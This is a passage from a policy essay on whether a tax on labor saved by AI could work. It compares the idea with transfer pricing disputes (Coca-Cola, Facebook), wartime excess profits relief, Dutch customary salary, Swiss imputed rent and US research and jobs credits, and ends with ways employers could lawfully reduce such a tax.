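In *Amazon.com v. Commissioner*, described by Kochman and Smiley, Amazon challenged a tax bill of $234 million. The company and the IRS disagreed about what Amazon had transferred to its affiliate in Luxembourg. The IRS valued the European business as a whole, including its workforce and growth prospects, but the Tax Court ruled in 2017 that the regulations then in force covered only assets that a company could sell separately. The court gave the website technology a useful life of seven years. An appeals court upheld the ruling in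 2019, ending the case, but remarked that the IRS would have won under the newer rules.

Medtronic's dispute concerned royalties that its factory in Puerto Rico paid for the right to make pacemakers and similar devices. The question was whether a patent settlement with a rival, Pacesetter, was a good comparable. The Tax Court relied on the settlement in 2016, and an appeals court sent the case back in 2018 for a closer look. In 2022 the Tax Court combined several methods and set a royalty of 48.8 percent of sales. The appeals court rejected that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back again. The case still appears to be open, about twenty years after the tax years in question.

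### Coca-Cola

Coca-Cola's foreign plants make the concentrate that bottlers turn into drinks, and they pay the US company for its brands and recipes. Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola's $18B Tax Case?* describes the formula that the company and the IRS agreed on in 1996 to settle an audit. Each plant kept profit equal to 10 percent of its sales and split the remaining profit equally with the US company.

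Suppose a plant had sales of $100 million and a profit of $60 million before paying the parent. Under the formula, it would keep $10 million plus half of the other $50 million, for a total of $35 million, and the parent would get $25 million. Coca-Cola kept using the formula after the years covered by the settlement, but for 2007 to 2009 the IRS dropped it and compared the plants with independent bottlers. If bottlers earned 20 percent on their assets and the plant in this example had assets of $75 million, it would keep $15 million and the parent would get $45 million.

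The Tax Court accepted the bottlers as comparables in 2020. In *US*, Martin and Bettge of the accounting firm KPMG called this a rare win for the government. The court entered its final decision only in August 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola's $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*.

Coca-Cola then paid $6 billion in tax and interest, and applying the same method to later years could cost it another $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026). Coca-Cola argues on appeal that abandoning the formula retroactively was a "classic bait and switch," as Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Weighs Coca-Cola IRS Clash Over Transfer Pricing Methodology Change-Up* reports. The company also cites an October 2025 ruling in which another appeals court sided with 3M and limited the IRS's power to reallocate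 foreign income.

The Eleventh Circuit heard Coca-Cola's appeal in June 2026 and asked both sides whether the IRS had acted arbitrarily, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary*. The judges appear not to have ruled yet, so the company could still get its $6 billion back. Under an automation tax, an employer that had agreed on a baseline with officials one year would want to know whether it could rely on it the next.

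### How the court priced Facebook's technology

The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) shows in the most detail how a judge arrives at an estimated value. In September 2010 Facebook, now called Meta, gave its Irish affiliate the rights outside the United States and Canada to its existing technology, user relationships and brand. The IRS valued these rights at $13.88 billion in 2016. A month before trial, it valued them at up to $21.15 billion, then argued for $19.945 billion.

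The court used the "income method," which calculates the buy-in as the difference in value between two situations. In the actual deal, the affiliate helped pay for future technology and owned the rights to it abroad. In the alternative, it would have licensed the technology and sold advertising without funding development. The license never existed, so this part of the calculation is as hypothetical as the staff an insurer would have employed without AI.

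The two sides disagreed mainly about three inputs.

| Input | IRS | Facebook | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of worldwide revenue in 2013 | $10 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Discount rate for the actual deal | 14.44% | 19.36% | 17.7% |
| What the affiliate would earn for selling ads under a license | Its costs plus 8% | 21.3% of revenue | Its costs plus 13.9% |

The higher forecast included $1.9 billion from products that Facebook had not yet thought of. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had added that amount to challenge his staff, so the court left it out. Actual revenue in 2013 was $7.87 billion.

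The discount rate was harder to settle. The experts proposed rates from 14.44 percent to more than 20 percent, and Judge Pugh wrote that she had taken their testimony with "a large shaker of salt to compensate for their advocacy." She thought the right rate lay between 16.95 and 18.49 percent and described the search for it as "fishing through the record." She chose 17.7 percent, which was close to the midpoint and was the rate Facebook's accountants had originally used.

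With these inputs, the IRS expert's spreadsheet model gave a value of $7.786 billion. The court left the exact figure for later and admitted that it did not understand the model in detail. The provisional value is about 11 percent of the way from Facebook's figure to the IRS's.

Commentators disagreed about who had won. Bloomberg Tax's headline, *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*, reflects the court's support for the IRS's method and regulations. But Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain note in *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025) that many people saw the ruling as a victory for the company, and the dollar figures support that reading. In December 2025 the two sides were still arguing over how to apply the ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New Meta Tax Fight Debuts IRS Transfer Pricing 'Double Tap'* (2025).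 Either side could still appeal then, and no appeals court appears to have ruled since.

### Waiting to see what happened

One remedy is to check the forecast against what the technology later earned. In 1986 Congress required payments for intangibles to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible." A House committee had complained that comparable deals between unrelated companies often didn't exist.

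Under the current cost-sharing rules, the IRS can divide the present value of the affiliate's profits by the present value of its total investment, including the buy-in. If the ratio is above 1.5, or above 1.25 when the company's paperwork is inadequate, the IRS can usually reprice the deal. If the vendor's Irish affiliate invested $60 million in all and its profits turned out to be worth $180 million, the ratio would be 3, and the IRS could demand a larger payment even if the original forecast was honest.

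Meta may be the first company to test this power in court. In December 2025 it challenged a $16 billion tax claim for 2017 to 2019, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). This is Meta's third Tax Court case over the 2010 deal, according to The Irish Times' *US authorities hit Meta with 16bn tax claim related to Irish transfers* (2025).

Meta says the IRS wants a "do-over" of the case it has already tried (Moses 2026, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS replies that the earlier ruling doesn't prevent it from making adjustments over the life of the arrangement, and it was still defending its regulations in September 2026 (Law360, *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*). Curtis and colleagues think these adjustments may serve the IRS better than disputing forecasts, on which it largely lost in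 Veritas, Amazon and Facebook. But the power to make them remains largely untested forty years after Congress passed the rule.

The OECD has a milder version for hard-to-value intangibles. Officials may treat later results as evidence that the original price was wrong, but the company can answer that its forecast was reasonable and that nobody could have foreseen what followed. Officials also accept the price if the actual results would have changed it by no more than 20 percent. They would leave the vendor's $42.9 million buy-in alone if it should have been $50 million, but the company would have to defend its forecast if it should have been $76.9 million. Little public evidence shows how much extra tax this rule has raised.

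Later results would help much less in estimating saved labor. Much of the Facebook dispute came from the company's forecast, and anyone can compare its forecast for 2013 with its revenue that year. But an insurer's payroll in 2030 will not show how many clerks it would have employed without AI. Some inputs in the Facebook case, such as the value of the hypothetical license, can't be checked against later results either.

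### Who did the work?

The OECD also changed its guidance so that legally owning an intangible is no longer enough to claim the profit from it. Officials look at which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the intangible, and which ones control the risks and can afford to bear them. A tax-haven company that owns a brand but has no staff would earn little more than a return on its money.

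This works well against empty shells, but a multinational can respond by moving some managers to the affiliate. US cost-sharing rules also differ. The IRS's expert argued that Facebook's Irish affiliate had too little capital of its own to bear much risk. The U.S. Tax Court answered that the risk the affiliate had agreed to bear mattered, not the risk it could have borne before the deal.

The test of who did the work reduces arguments about who should be taxed, but not about how much an intangible is worth. It would add little to a tax on saved labor costs, because the taxpayer is the employer whose wage bill fell.

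### Agreeing on a price in advance

A company can avoid many of these disputes by asking the tax authority to approve its pricing method beforehand. This approval, called an advance pricing agreement, usually lasts about five years. The company discloses its forecasts and details of its business, and if it then follows the method, officials accept the result. When a second country is involved, its tax authority can join the agreement so that the two countries don't tax the same profit twice.

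For saved labor, the insurer and the tax authority might agree, before the insurer began using the AI, on a baseline of 100 clerks that would rise each year by half the percentage growth in claims. If claims grew by 20 percent, the baseline would be 110 and the insurer would owe $306,000 in tax on 40 jobs. Both sides would know the rule, even though nobody could prove that 110 was right.

Such agreements give companies certainty, but they typically take more than three years to negotiate. The IRS completed 156 in 2023. If 1 percent of the roughly six million employers in the United States wanted an agreement on their baseline, the IRS would need almost 400 years to finish at that pace. It could hire more people or offer a standard agreement, but a standard agreement for thousands of employers would effectively be a general rule.

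### Fixed returns

The OECD adopted a rule of this kind in 2024 for companies that buy goods from a related company and resell them wholesale. Under "Amount B," a table sets a distributor's profit at between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of its sales, depending on its industry, assets, and operating expenses. If the table gives 3 percent, a distributor with sales of $50 million reports a profit of $1.5 million, and nobody has to search for comparables.

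Amount B is simple partly because it excludes the hard cases. A distributor that owns a valuable intangible or makes some other unique contribution can't use it, and neither can one that sells services or digital goods. Countries can also choose whether to adopt it. If only one of the two countries in a deal adopts it, the other may still insist on a different profit. Amount B is too new for anyone to know how many disputes it will prevent.

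A government could set fixed percentages for saved labor too, for example by assuming that AI replaces 10 percent of the clerks at every insurer that uses it. The numbers in Amount B come from the accounts of independent distributors, but a table of saved labor would have to rely on studies of AI adoption whose findings conflict even on whether employment rises or falls.

### Dividing profit by formula

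Formulary apportionment gives up on the hypothetical price altogether. It adds up a group's profit and divides it among the places where the group does business, according to factors such as sales, payroll and property. US states have long divided corporate profit this way. A state that gives equal weight to payroll and sales would use:

**profit taxed in the state = total profit × (state's share of payroll + state's share of sales) ÷ 2**

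Suppose the insurer makes half its sales in each of two states, and before the AI it had 60 clerks in one and 40 in the other. The first state could tax 55 percent of the insurer's profit. If all 30 job losses are in that state, its share of payroll falls from 60 to about 43 percent, and it can tax only about 46 percent of the profit. On a profit of $2.9 million, the state that lost the jobs also loses roughly $250,000 of taxable profit, and the employer has a reason to move the remaining jobs. Many states now use only sales, which are harder to relocate.

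Formulas avoid disputes over the price of Facebook's software, but a formula needs a known total to divide, and nobody knows the total for saved labor. Congress could come closest to this by deciding how much payroll tax it wants to replace and dividing that sum among employers according to their AI spending or profit. This would be easy to administer, but each employer's bill would not depend on the labor it had saved.

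### Could it work for every employer?

Supporters of a savings tax can fairly say that governments do collect tax on estimated values, and that most of the money comes without a trial because companies report their own estimates. Facebook's affiliate paid about $100 million in royalties for 2010 based on the $6.3 billion valuation, and the US company included them in its income before any judge looked at the case. Employers would probably also report some estimate of their savings if the law required it and penalized careless ones.

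However, companies choose estimates that suit them, and in most of these cases the courts have stayed much closer to the company's figure than to the IRS's. Suppose the insurer uses the outsourcing baseline and reports a tax of $114,750, while officials use the old-productivity baseline and claim $382,500. If a judge moved proportionally as far toward the officials' figure as the court did for Facebook, the tax would rise by about $29,000, which is probably less than one side would pay its economist.

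The experience with intangibles doesn't extend to every employer, mainly because a dispute worth billions can justify years of work by specialists, but one worth a few hundred thousand dollars seldom can. Officials would have to accept most employers' estimates or use a fixed rule. They would also face a new estimate every year, since the insurer's baseline changes with its business. Facebook and its affiliate, by contrast, agreed on one large transfer that still governs payments years later.

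Delay would be a problem even for employers that could afford a trial. At the pace of these cases, a dispute over a firm's 2027 staffing would get its first ruling between 2037 and 2042. By then the managers who made the decisions might have left, and the clerks would have drawn any benefits the tax was meant to fund years earlier.

A legislature could limit the tax to very large employers, much as transfer pricing disputes mostly involve multinationals. If a company used AI to eliminate 20,000 US jobs paying $100,000 each, $306 million a year in payroll tax would be at stake, enough to justify a serious investigation. But the limit would exclude smaller firms, which accounted for the whole employment gap that Bonin and colleagues found in Denmark.

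## Other taxes that rest on a hypothetical amount

Governments have also taxed small businesses and homeowners on amounts that nobody earned or paid. Some of these taxes lasted for decades, but another led to lawsuits that courts were still deciding almost twenty years after the tax ended.

### Normal profit in wartime

During the Second World War, the United States taxed corporate profits above a "normal" level. That level was usually 95 percent of the company's average profit from 1936 to 1939, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950). A company could instead base it on a return on its invested capital.

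Suppose a company averaged $200,000 a year before the war and made $500,000 in 1945. Its normal profit was $190,000, another $10,000 was exempt, and the tax applied to the remaining $300,000. The rate by the end of the war was 85.5 percent after a postwar refund, so the company owed $256,500.

This formula was harsh on a company that had lost a year's production to a fire or strike in 1938, and didn't work at all for a company founded in 1940. Section 722 of the tax code let such companies reconstruct what they would normally have earned. It also covered companies that had changed their business before the war in a way that raised their earning power. According to the text quoted in *United States Rubber Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a company had to prove that its tax was excessive and establish a "fair and just amount representing normal earnings." If the company in the example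 could show that its normal profit had been $300,000 instead of $200,000, its excess profits tax would fall by $81,225.

Companies filed 54,561 claims, asking for $6.5 billion in tax reductions. The Bureau of Internal Revenue's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1952) gives their status in June 1951, almost six years after the war.

| Status in June 1951 | Claims |
|---|---|
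| Allowed at least in part | 14,440 |
| Disallowed | 17,084 |
| Withdrawn | 10,636 |
| Dropped because no tax was due | 3,428 |
| Still pending | 8,973 |

The pending claims were a sixth of all claims by number but about 60 percent by value. The Bureau, the forerunner of the IRS, had created an Excess Profits Tax Council in 1946 to handle the claims. By 1950 the Council had 24 members and 67 accountants, lawyers and economists. The equivalent of about 250 full-time agents also worked on claims in the field.

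In the claims the Council closed, companies won about 11.5 percent of the reductions they had asked for. Officials may have been strict, but some companies asked for a lot. In *Hewitt-Robins Inc. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, the company tentatively based its normal profit on its results from 1925 to 1928, before the Depression. In *Nat'l Screw & Mfg. Co. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, the company claimed a normal profit of up to $1.19 million, and in 1959 the Tax Court set it at between $465,000 and $475,000.

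According to the IRS, about 600 corporations still had claims totaling about $800 million before the Tax Court in June 1954. A decade later, Withey (1964) was still ruling on a carmaker's claims for 1942 to 1945 in *Overland Corporation v. Commissioner*.

When Congress revived the tax for the Korean War, the Senate Finance Committee complained that section 722's "tailor made" reconstructions caused long delays, favored companies that could afford to prepare a case, and depended largely on subjective judgment. Congress kept a formula based on past profit but replaced the reconstructions with more formulas. A company with several abnormal years could calculate a substitute profit by multiplying its total assets by its industry's average rate of return. A company with $10 million in assets and an industry average of 8 percent would have a substitute profit of $800,000.

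The lawyer John Alexander called this the "despair approach." He pointed out in *General Relief Provisions of the Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1951) that the formula ignored how well a company used its assets. A company that normally earned 15 percent would get the same $800,000 as a badly run competitor, so its relief would match the harm only by chance.

The Tax Foundation concluded that the whole tax was difficult to administer and that fair relief might be impossible. More recently, the legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah has supported a new excess profits tax based on average past earnings, according to Tax Notes. The wartime record partly supports both positions, because officials could apply the basic formula from a company's accounts but struggled whenever they had to work out what an individual company would have earned.

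Last year's headcount is the same kind of formula, and employers would ask for exceptions to it too. The insurer in the running example would say that it had planned to outsource some work, so its baseline should be 85 clerks, not 100. In five years, the Council acted on claims from 9,881 corporations. If 1 percent of US employers asked for an exception, officials would have to deal with about six times that many employers.

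### What should an owner be paid?

The owner of a small company can often choose whether to take money out as salary or as a dividend, which governments tax differently. The Netherlands limits this choice by taxing owner-directors on a "customary salary." Eerste Kamer (2026), a government document sent to the Dutch senate, describes the rule. The salary is the highest of three amounts:

- the wage for the most comparable job
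- the highest wage of any employee at the company or a related one
- a standard amount, €58,000 in 2026

If the company can show that the most comparable job pays less than the highest amount, the lower wage applies. Suppose a design company's best-paid employee earns €70,000, and directors of similar companies earn €62,000. The owner's customary salary starts at €70,000, but the company can reduce it to €62,000 with evidence of what those directors earn. Similar evidence might reduce the customary salary of an owner who works half time to below €58,000.

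A Dutch company owes payroll tax on its owner's customary salary even if it pays the owner less, according to a document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. This makes it the closest existing tax to Oberson's imputed salary for robots, though the owner, unlike a robot, is a person whose job other people also do for pay.

The company has to prove that a lower wage is justified, as the accounting firm BDO notes in its *Beslisboom gebruikelijk loon (2026)*. If an owner reports a salary of €20,000, officials can compare it with the standard amount and wait for the company to explain the difference. The standard amount is much less useful for an owner who could earn €200,000 elsewhere, because officials then have to establish what the job is worth.

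An evaluation in Officiële Bekendmakingen found that both tax officials and advisers have difficulty estimating the exact wage, and that owners with higher incomes do considerably more to reduce their tax. In 2026 the government saw little basis for a general increase in the standard amount, according to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. It also concluded that varying the amount with a company's payroll would help with relatively few owners and could make the rule much less efficient. The government instead plans to study whether a uniform valuation method is feasible. The tax authority is analyzing how often companies correctly apply the rule, which is more than 25 years old.

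The United States has a similar rule for S corporations, companies whose profit is taxable on the owners' own returns, but it sets no standard amount. An owner who works for the company owes payroll tax on salary but not on other payments from the company's profit. The IRS therefore treats those payments as wages up to "reasonable compensation" for the owner's work, as explained in Rivkin Radler's *Are the Feds Getting Ready to Kick Your “S”?*

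Suppose a dentist's company makes $200,000 before paying its owner. The dentist takes $50,000 as salary and $150,000 as profit, and payroll tax is $7,650. If reasonable pay is $120,000, the tax should be $18,360. To collect the missing $10,710, an official would need to find out what dentists in the area earn and how much this one worked, and might then have to defend the estimate of reasonable pay in court.

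In August 2021, TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reported that the IRS selected less than 1 percent of S corporations for examination. In those examinations, nearly half of the agents did not evaluate the owner's pay, including in cases where a sole owner may have reported no salary. Financial Advisor's *S Corporations May Face Tougher Tax Scrutiny* counts 14.8 million returns and about 32,000 audits from 2016 to 2018. Officials flagged pay as an issue in 14 percent of the returns they selected, which would be about one in every 3,300 returns overall.

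The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) estimated that S corporations may have failed to report nearly $25 billion in officer pay, on which they would have owed more than $3 billion in payroll contributions (Cameron, 2021, *TIGTA Estimates $25B In Unreported S Corp. Officer Pay*). The IRS largely disagreed with TIGTA's conclusions, according to RSM's *Treasury watchdog* (2021). Even so, an owner who reports too little pay is clearly unlikely to be audited.

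The Dutch and American rules use the same hypothetical wage. A Dutch owner must justify reporting a salary below €58,000, while an American owner can report almost any salary and will probably never have to justify it. No study cited here compares compliance in the two countries, but a standard amount at least makes the lowest salaries easy to find.

### Rent that homeowners never paid

Swiss homeowners pay income tax on the rent they could have charged for the home they live in. The argument is that an owner who lives rent-free is better off than a tenant with the same income. According to UBS, each canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state) calculates the rent by its own method and reassesses it periodically, and owners can appeal.

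Owners can also deduct mortgage interest and maintenance. Suppose a canton sets the imputed rent on a house at 24,000 francs, and the owner spends 4,000 francs on maintenance and has a mortgage of 600,000 francs. At an interest rate of 1.5 percent, the interest is 9,000 francs and the house adds 11,000 francs to taxable income. At 5 percent, the interest is 30,000 francs and the house reduces taxable income by 10,000 francs.

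In September 2025, 57.7 percent of voters approved a reform that abolishes both the tax on imputed rent and several of the deductions, according to Lenz & Staehelin's *Abolition of the Taxation on Imputed Rental Value Tax*. *Popular vote on 28 September 2025*, from the official guide ch.ch, explains that the effect on government revenue will depend largely on mortgage rates. In its example, the reform reduces revenue when interest is at 1.5 percent and increases it when interest is at 5 percent.

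Mountain cantons opposed abolishing Switzerland's tax on imputed rental value because they collect it on many holiday homes. Parliament therefore tied abolition to a constitutional amendment that lets cantons introduce a special tax on second homes, according to Swissinfo's *Will Switzerland finally do away with imputed rental-value tax on homeowners?* The government later rejected the alpine cantons' request to wait until at least 2030, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss imputed rental value to be abolished in 2029*. Abolition takes effect on January 1, 2029. PostFinance's *What will change following the abolition of the rental value?* says it settles a decades-long dispute.

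Switzerland's experience suggests that officials can administer a tax on a hypothetical amount for a long time even if it remains unpopular. The tax was especially hard to defend to owners who had a valuable house but little cash. The insurer is better able to pay because automation actually saves it $900,000 a year. But if competition forces it to pass all of those savings on to customers, it too will owe tax on money it doesn't have.

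### Rewards for growth above a baseline

Tax credits can also depend on a hypothetical amount. The US research credit, which began in 1981, rewards companies for research spending above a base amount. The base is meant to approximate what the company would have spent without the credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016). Congress used formulas to set the base instead of asking officials to estimate it for each company, and the formulas have gone wrong in different ways.

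GAO's *Research Tax Credit* explains that until 1989 the base was the company's average research spending over the previous three years. Suppose the credit rate was 20 percent and a company that was always above its base spent an extra $100. It received $20 more in credit that year. But the $100 also raised its base by $33.33 in each of the next three years, which reduced its credit by $6.67 a year, or $20 in total. The company therefore gained only from getting the credit early, which was worth about $1.85 at 5 percent interest.

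A savings tax that always measured savings against the previous year's headcount would have a related problem. The insurer would pay for 30 saved jobs in the first year. It would start and finish the second year with 70 clerks and owe nothing, although the government would still be losing the payroll tax on the other 30.

In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a base that multiplied a company's recent sales by a fixed ratio, its research spending relative to sales in the mid-1980s. GAO (1995) found that this base could become too generous for some companies and too restrictive for others. The following two companies each have sales of $100 million and now spend $8 million on research.

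| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of sales in the 1980s | 5% | 10% |
| Base amount today | $5 million | $10 million |
| What it would spend without any credit | $8 million | $6 million |
| True extra research | None | $2 million |
| Credit at 20% | $600,000 | None |

GAO's *The Research Tax Credit's Design and Administration Can Be Improved* (2009) again examined the credit's design. According to GAO, Congress had still not updated the historical period by January 2024.

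Companies can now choose a simpler credit of up to 14 percent of research spending above half their average for the past three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit*. A company that spends $8 million on research every year can get $560,000 a year without increasing its research. This formula is easy to apply mainly because it is no longer designed to closely estimate what the company would have spent without the credit.

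The New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978 used 102 percent of an employer's previous-year employment as its baseline. The employer received half of the first $4,200 in wages for each employee above that number. An insurer that grew from 100 clerks to 110 would have received $2,100 for each of eight clerks, or $16,800, even if it had always planned to hire them. It would have received nothing if it had kept 100 clerks because of the credit instead of shrinking to 90.

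In *Employment in Construction and Distribution Industries*, Bishop estimated that the credit created between 150,000 and 670,000 of the more than one million jobs added in construction and retailing from mid-1977 to mid-1978. The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, even though the estimates cover whole industries. The study also found evidence that the credit shortened the average working week. Because the credit covered only the first $4,200 of each person's wages, it made two part-time workers more attractive than one full-time worker.

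The Targeted Jobs Tax Credit rewarded employers for hiring people from disadvantaged groups. Bishop (1993), in *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit create jobs at subsidized firms?*, estimated that at least 70 percent of the credits went to workers the employers would have hired anyway.

Errors like these are easier to tolerate in a credit than in a tax. A company that gets a $600,000 credit for research it had already planned has no reason to sue. With an equally large error in a savings tax, a company that had saved no labor would owe $600,000.

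### How saved labor compares

The table compares these cases with a tax on saved labor. The numbers of taxpayers are approximate.

| | Market for the hypothetical item | Fixed minimum or formula | Number of taxpayers | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 722 | None for one company's normal profit | Only for companies that didn't seek relief | 54,561 claims | On the company |
| Dutch customary salary | Wages for similar jobs | €58,000 | Hundreds of thousands | On the company, if it wants a lower wage |
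| S corporation pay | Wages for similar jobs | None | 5 million returns a year | In practice, officials must first challenge the salary |
| Swiss imputed rent | Rents for similar homes | Set by each canton | More than a million | On the owner to appeal |
| Research credit | None for research a company would have done | Formula based on past spending | Tens of thousands | On the company, for what it spent |
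| Saved labor | Wages for similar jobs, but nothing for the number of jobs | Possible, such as last year's headcount | Six million US employers | Could be on the employer |

The Dutch director does actual work and the Swiss house exists, so officials only need to estimate a salary or a rent. To tax saved labor, they would need to estimate both its price and how much was saved. Transfer pricing differs from saved labor in the same way, since it also requires only a price. In that respect, the closest case is the normal profit that companies tried to prove under section 722.

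A tax on a hypothetical amount can cover many taxpayers if a standard method works for most of them. Swiss cantons value more than a million homes this way. The Excess Profits Tax Council had far fewer claims, but it had to investigate each one separately. A tax on every employer's labor savings would therefore also need a formula.

Putting the burden of proof on employers would help only if officials had a fixed amount to use when an employer proved nothing. Section 722 put the burden on companies, but officials still had to examine every reconstruction a company submitted. If the baseline started at 100 clerks, the insurer would owe $229,500 unless it could justify a lower number. A Dutch company can justify a lower salary by showing what other people earn, but the insurer's best evidence would be its own plans.

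Congress could avoid these arguments by allowing no individual exceptions, or only exceptions calculated by formula, as it did in 1950. Suppose it assumed that every insurer would need 16 clerks per $1 million of revenue without AI. With revenue of $7 million, the insurer would have a baseline of 112 clerks and owe $321,300 for 42 saved jobs. If a more efficient insurer with the same revenue had always needed only 84 clerks, and it bought an AI system that replaced none of them, it would still owe $214,200 because it employed 28 fewer clerks than the baseline.

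## How firms could reduce a tax on saved labor

A company could lawfully reduce a savings tax by changing when it hires, what work it outsources and which subsidiary employs whom. It may not tell officials that software had nothing to do with a layoff when its own plans show otherwise. Audits and penalties can deter such false reports, but the government can stop lawful planning only by changing the rules.

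In the calculations below, the headcount baseline is the number of clerks the insurer employs at the end of the year before it starts using AI. The insurer owes $7,650 a year for each clerk fewer than that. At the 6 percent rate assumed earlier, New York's A3719 would charge $3,000 once for each displaced clerk. An insurer that openly replaces 30 clerks would owe $229,500 a year under the baseline tax, or $90,000 once under A3719.

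### Shrinking without layoffs

A firm can avoid a tax on displaced workers by not replacing people who leave. Many firms already shrink this way without such a tax. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described anyone losing a job. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned, and most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy.

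A3719 would tax almost none of these reductions. A headcount baseline would capture posts left empty but not the hires that firms never made, which may be more numerous. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, estimates that nine large software companies employed about 185,000 fewer people at the end of 2025 than their revenue would have implied before 2020, a gap of 16 percent. The gap may have causes other than AI, such as higher prices, which raise revenue without creating work.

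Few firms would choose attrition just to avoid a charge as small as A3719's. Keeping a surplus clerk costs the insurer about $54,000 a year, including the employer's payroll tax, so waiting more than about three weeks for someone to resign would cost more than the $3,000 surcharge.

Anecdotal evidence from China suggests that a heavier charge on layoffs would push firms toward staff reductions the charge doesn't cover. Chinese courts have ruled that replacing a worker with AI is not a lawful ground for dismissal. In one Hangzhou case, a man who checked the answers of AI models won 260,000 yuan, more than ten months of his old pay. Companies have responded by freezing hiring, cutting outsourced staff and leaving posts empty, according to the commentator 斯凯有话说 (2026), in *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* ("In the AI era, afraid to lay off and unwilling to hire"). When someone leaves, some managers have the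 remaining team cover the job with AI for three months before they consider hiring.

### Changing the order of events

The insurer could also lay off 30 clerks in December, have the others work overtime for a few weeks, and switch on the AI in January. Its baseline would then be 70 clerks, so it would owe no savings tax. Under A3719, the insurer would argue that no technology had replaced the clerks when they left. If officials found a software contract signed in November, they would have a good case for collecting the $90,000.

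The insurer could instead adopt the AI first, keep all 100 clerks for a while, and lay off 30 in the next recession. Poleg calls people in such jobs "unfired," because their employer could already manage without them. If the tax used a fixed baseline of 100 clerks, the insurer would only delay paying it. Under A3719, the insurer could truthfully cite falling sales as a reason for the layoffs, and officials would struggle to show that AI was the real cause.

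### Letting someone else automate

Instead of buying AI, the insurer could send 250,000 claims a year to a supplier that uses it. At $3 a claim, the work would cost $750,000, which is $150,000 more than the insurer's own AI system. If the savings tax covers only technology the taxpayer itself uses, the insurer saves $229,500 in tax and is $79,500 better off. A newly founded supplier would owe nothing either, because it never employed the clerks and has no baseline.

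A3719 doesn't specify whose technology has to replace the worker, so officials could still claim the $90,000. The insurer would reply that a supplier replaced its clerks.

Automation is even harder to link to lost jobs if a firm moves the jobs abroad first. If people at a foreign contractor take over the claims this year and the contractor automates the work two years later, no American loses a job at the time of the automation. Firms could also move the machines. Kovacev warns that a robot tax in San Francisco might lead firms to move their robots across the bay.

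Both taxes miss cuts to contractors, even when firms aren't trying to avoid tax. Faisal reports that Anthropic's customers cut contractors first, especially those offshore. If 30 of the insurer's 100 clerks had been contractors, it could have ended their contracts without changing its number of employees.

The table shows the insurer's tax under three of these routes.

| What the insurer does | Headcount baseline | A3719 |
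|---|---|---|
| Adopts AI, then lays off 30 clerks | $229,500 a year | $90,000 once |
| Doesn't replace 10 clerks who resign each year for three years | $76,500, then $153,000, then $229,500 a year | None |
| Lays off 30 clerks in December and adopts AI in January | None | None, unless officials prove the link |
| Lays off 30 clerks and uses an automated supplier | None, unless the tax covers every fall in headcount | Disputed, up to $90,000 |

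### New labels and padded payrolls

Under A3719, the insurer could abolish the post of claims clerk, create a smaller number of "claims adviser" jobs and describe the AI as assisting the advisers. That description might be accurate for the 70 people who stay, but the insurer would be making a false report if it also denied that the AI took over the other 30 jobs.

New labels wouldn't help under a headcount baseline, which ignores the reason for a job loss.

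A firm could reduce the tax by padding its payroll after the baseline year. Padding it during the baseline year would usually raise the tax. If the tax is based on the number of employees, the insurer could replace its 70 full-time clerks with 40 full-time and 60 half-time ones. It would then have 100 employees working the same total hours, and it would owe no tax. Officials could prevent this by counting hours instead.

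If the law compares total pay instead, the owner could take $1.5 million of profit as a salary, which would bring the payroll back to $5 million. Counting each person's pay only up to a limit would prevent most of this. Kovacev also mentions featherbedding, or paying people whose work nobody needs, as a risk of tax breaks tied to wages. The risk is smaller here, because keeping an unneeded clerk costs about seven times as much as paying the tax.

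Adding workers before adopting AI can help a firm avoid the tax if the law's thresholds depend on firm size. Under New York's S1854, an employer with 250 workers would owe the surcharge after displacing 25 of them, while one with 251 would owe it only after displacing 50.

### Staying under a threshold

Thresholds also encourage firms to stay just below them or to split up. According to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, New Jersey's proposed AI Workforce Transition Act would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people because of AI. An employer could avoid that requirement by laying off 24.

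The best-known evidence on such behavior comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and share profits with their staff. Tax data show an unusually large number of firms with exactly 49 employees. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the rules as a one-time cost plus a continuing payroll tax. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) estimates that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent variable charge.

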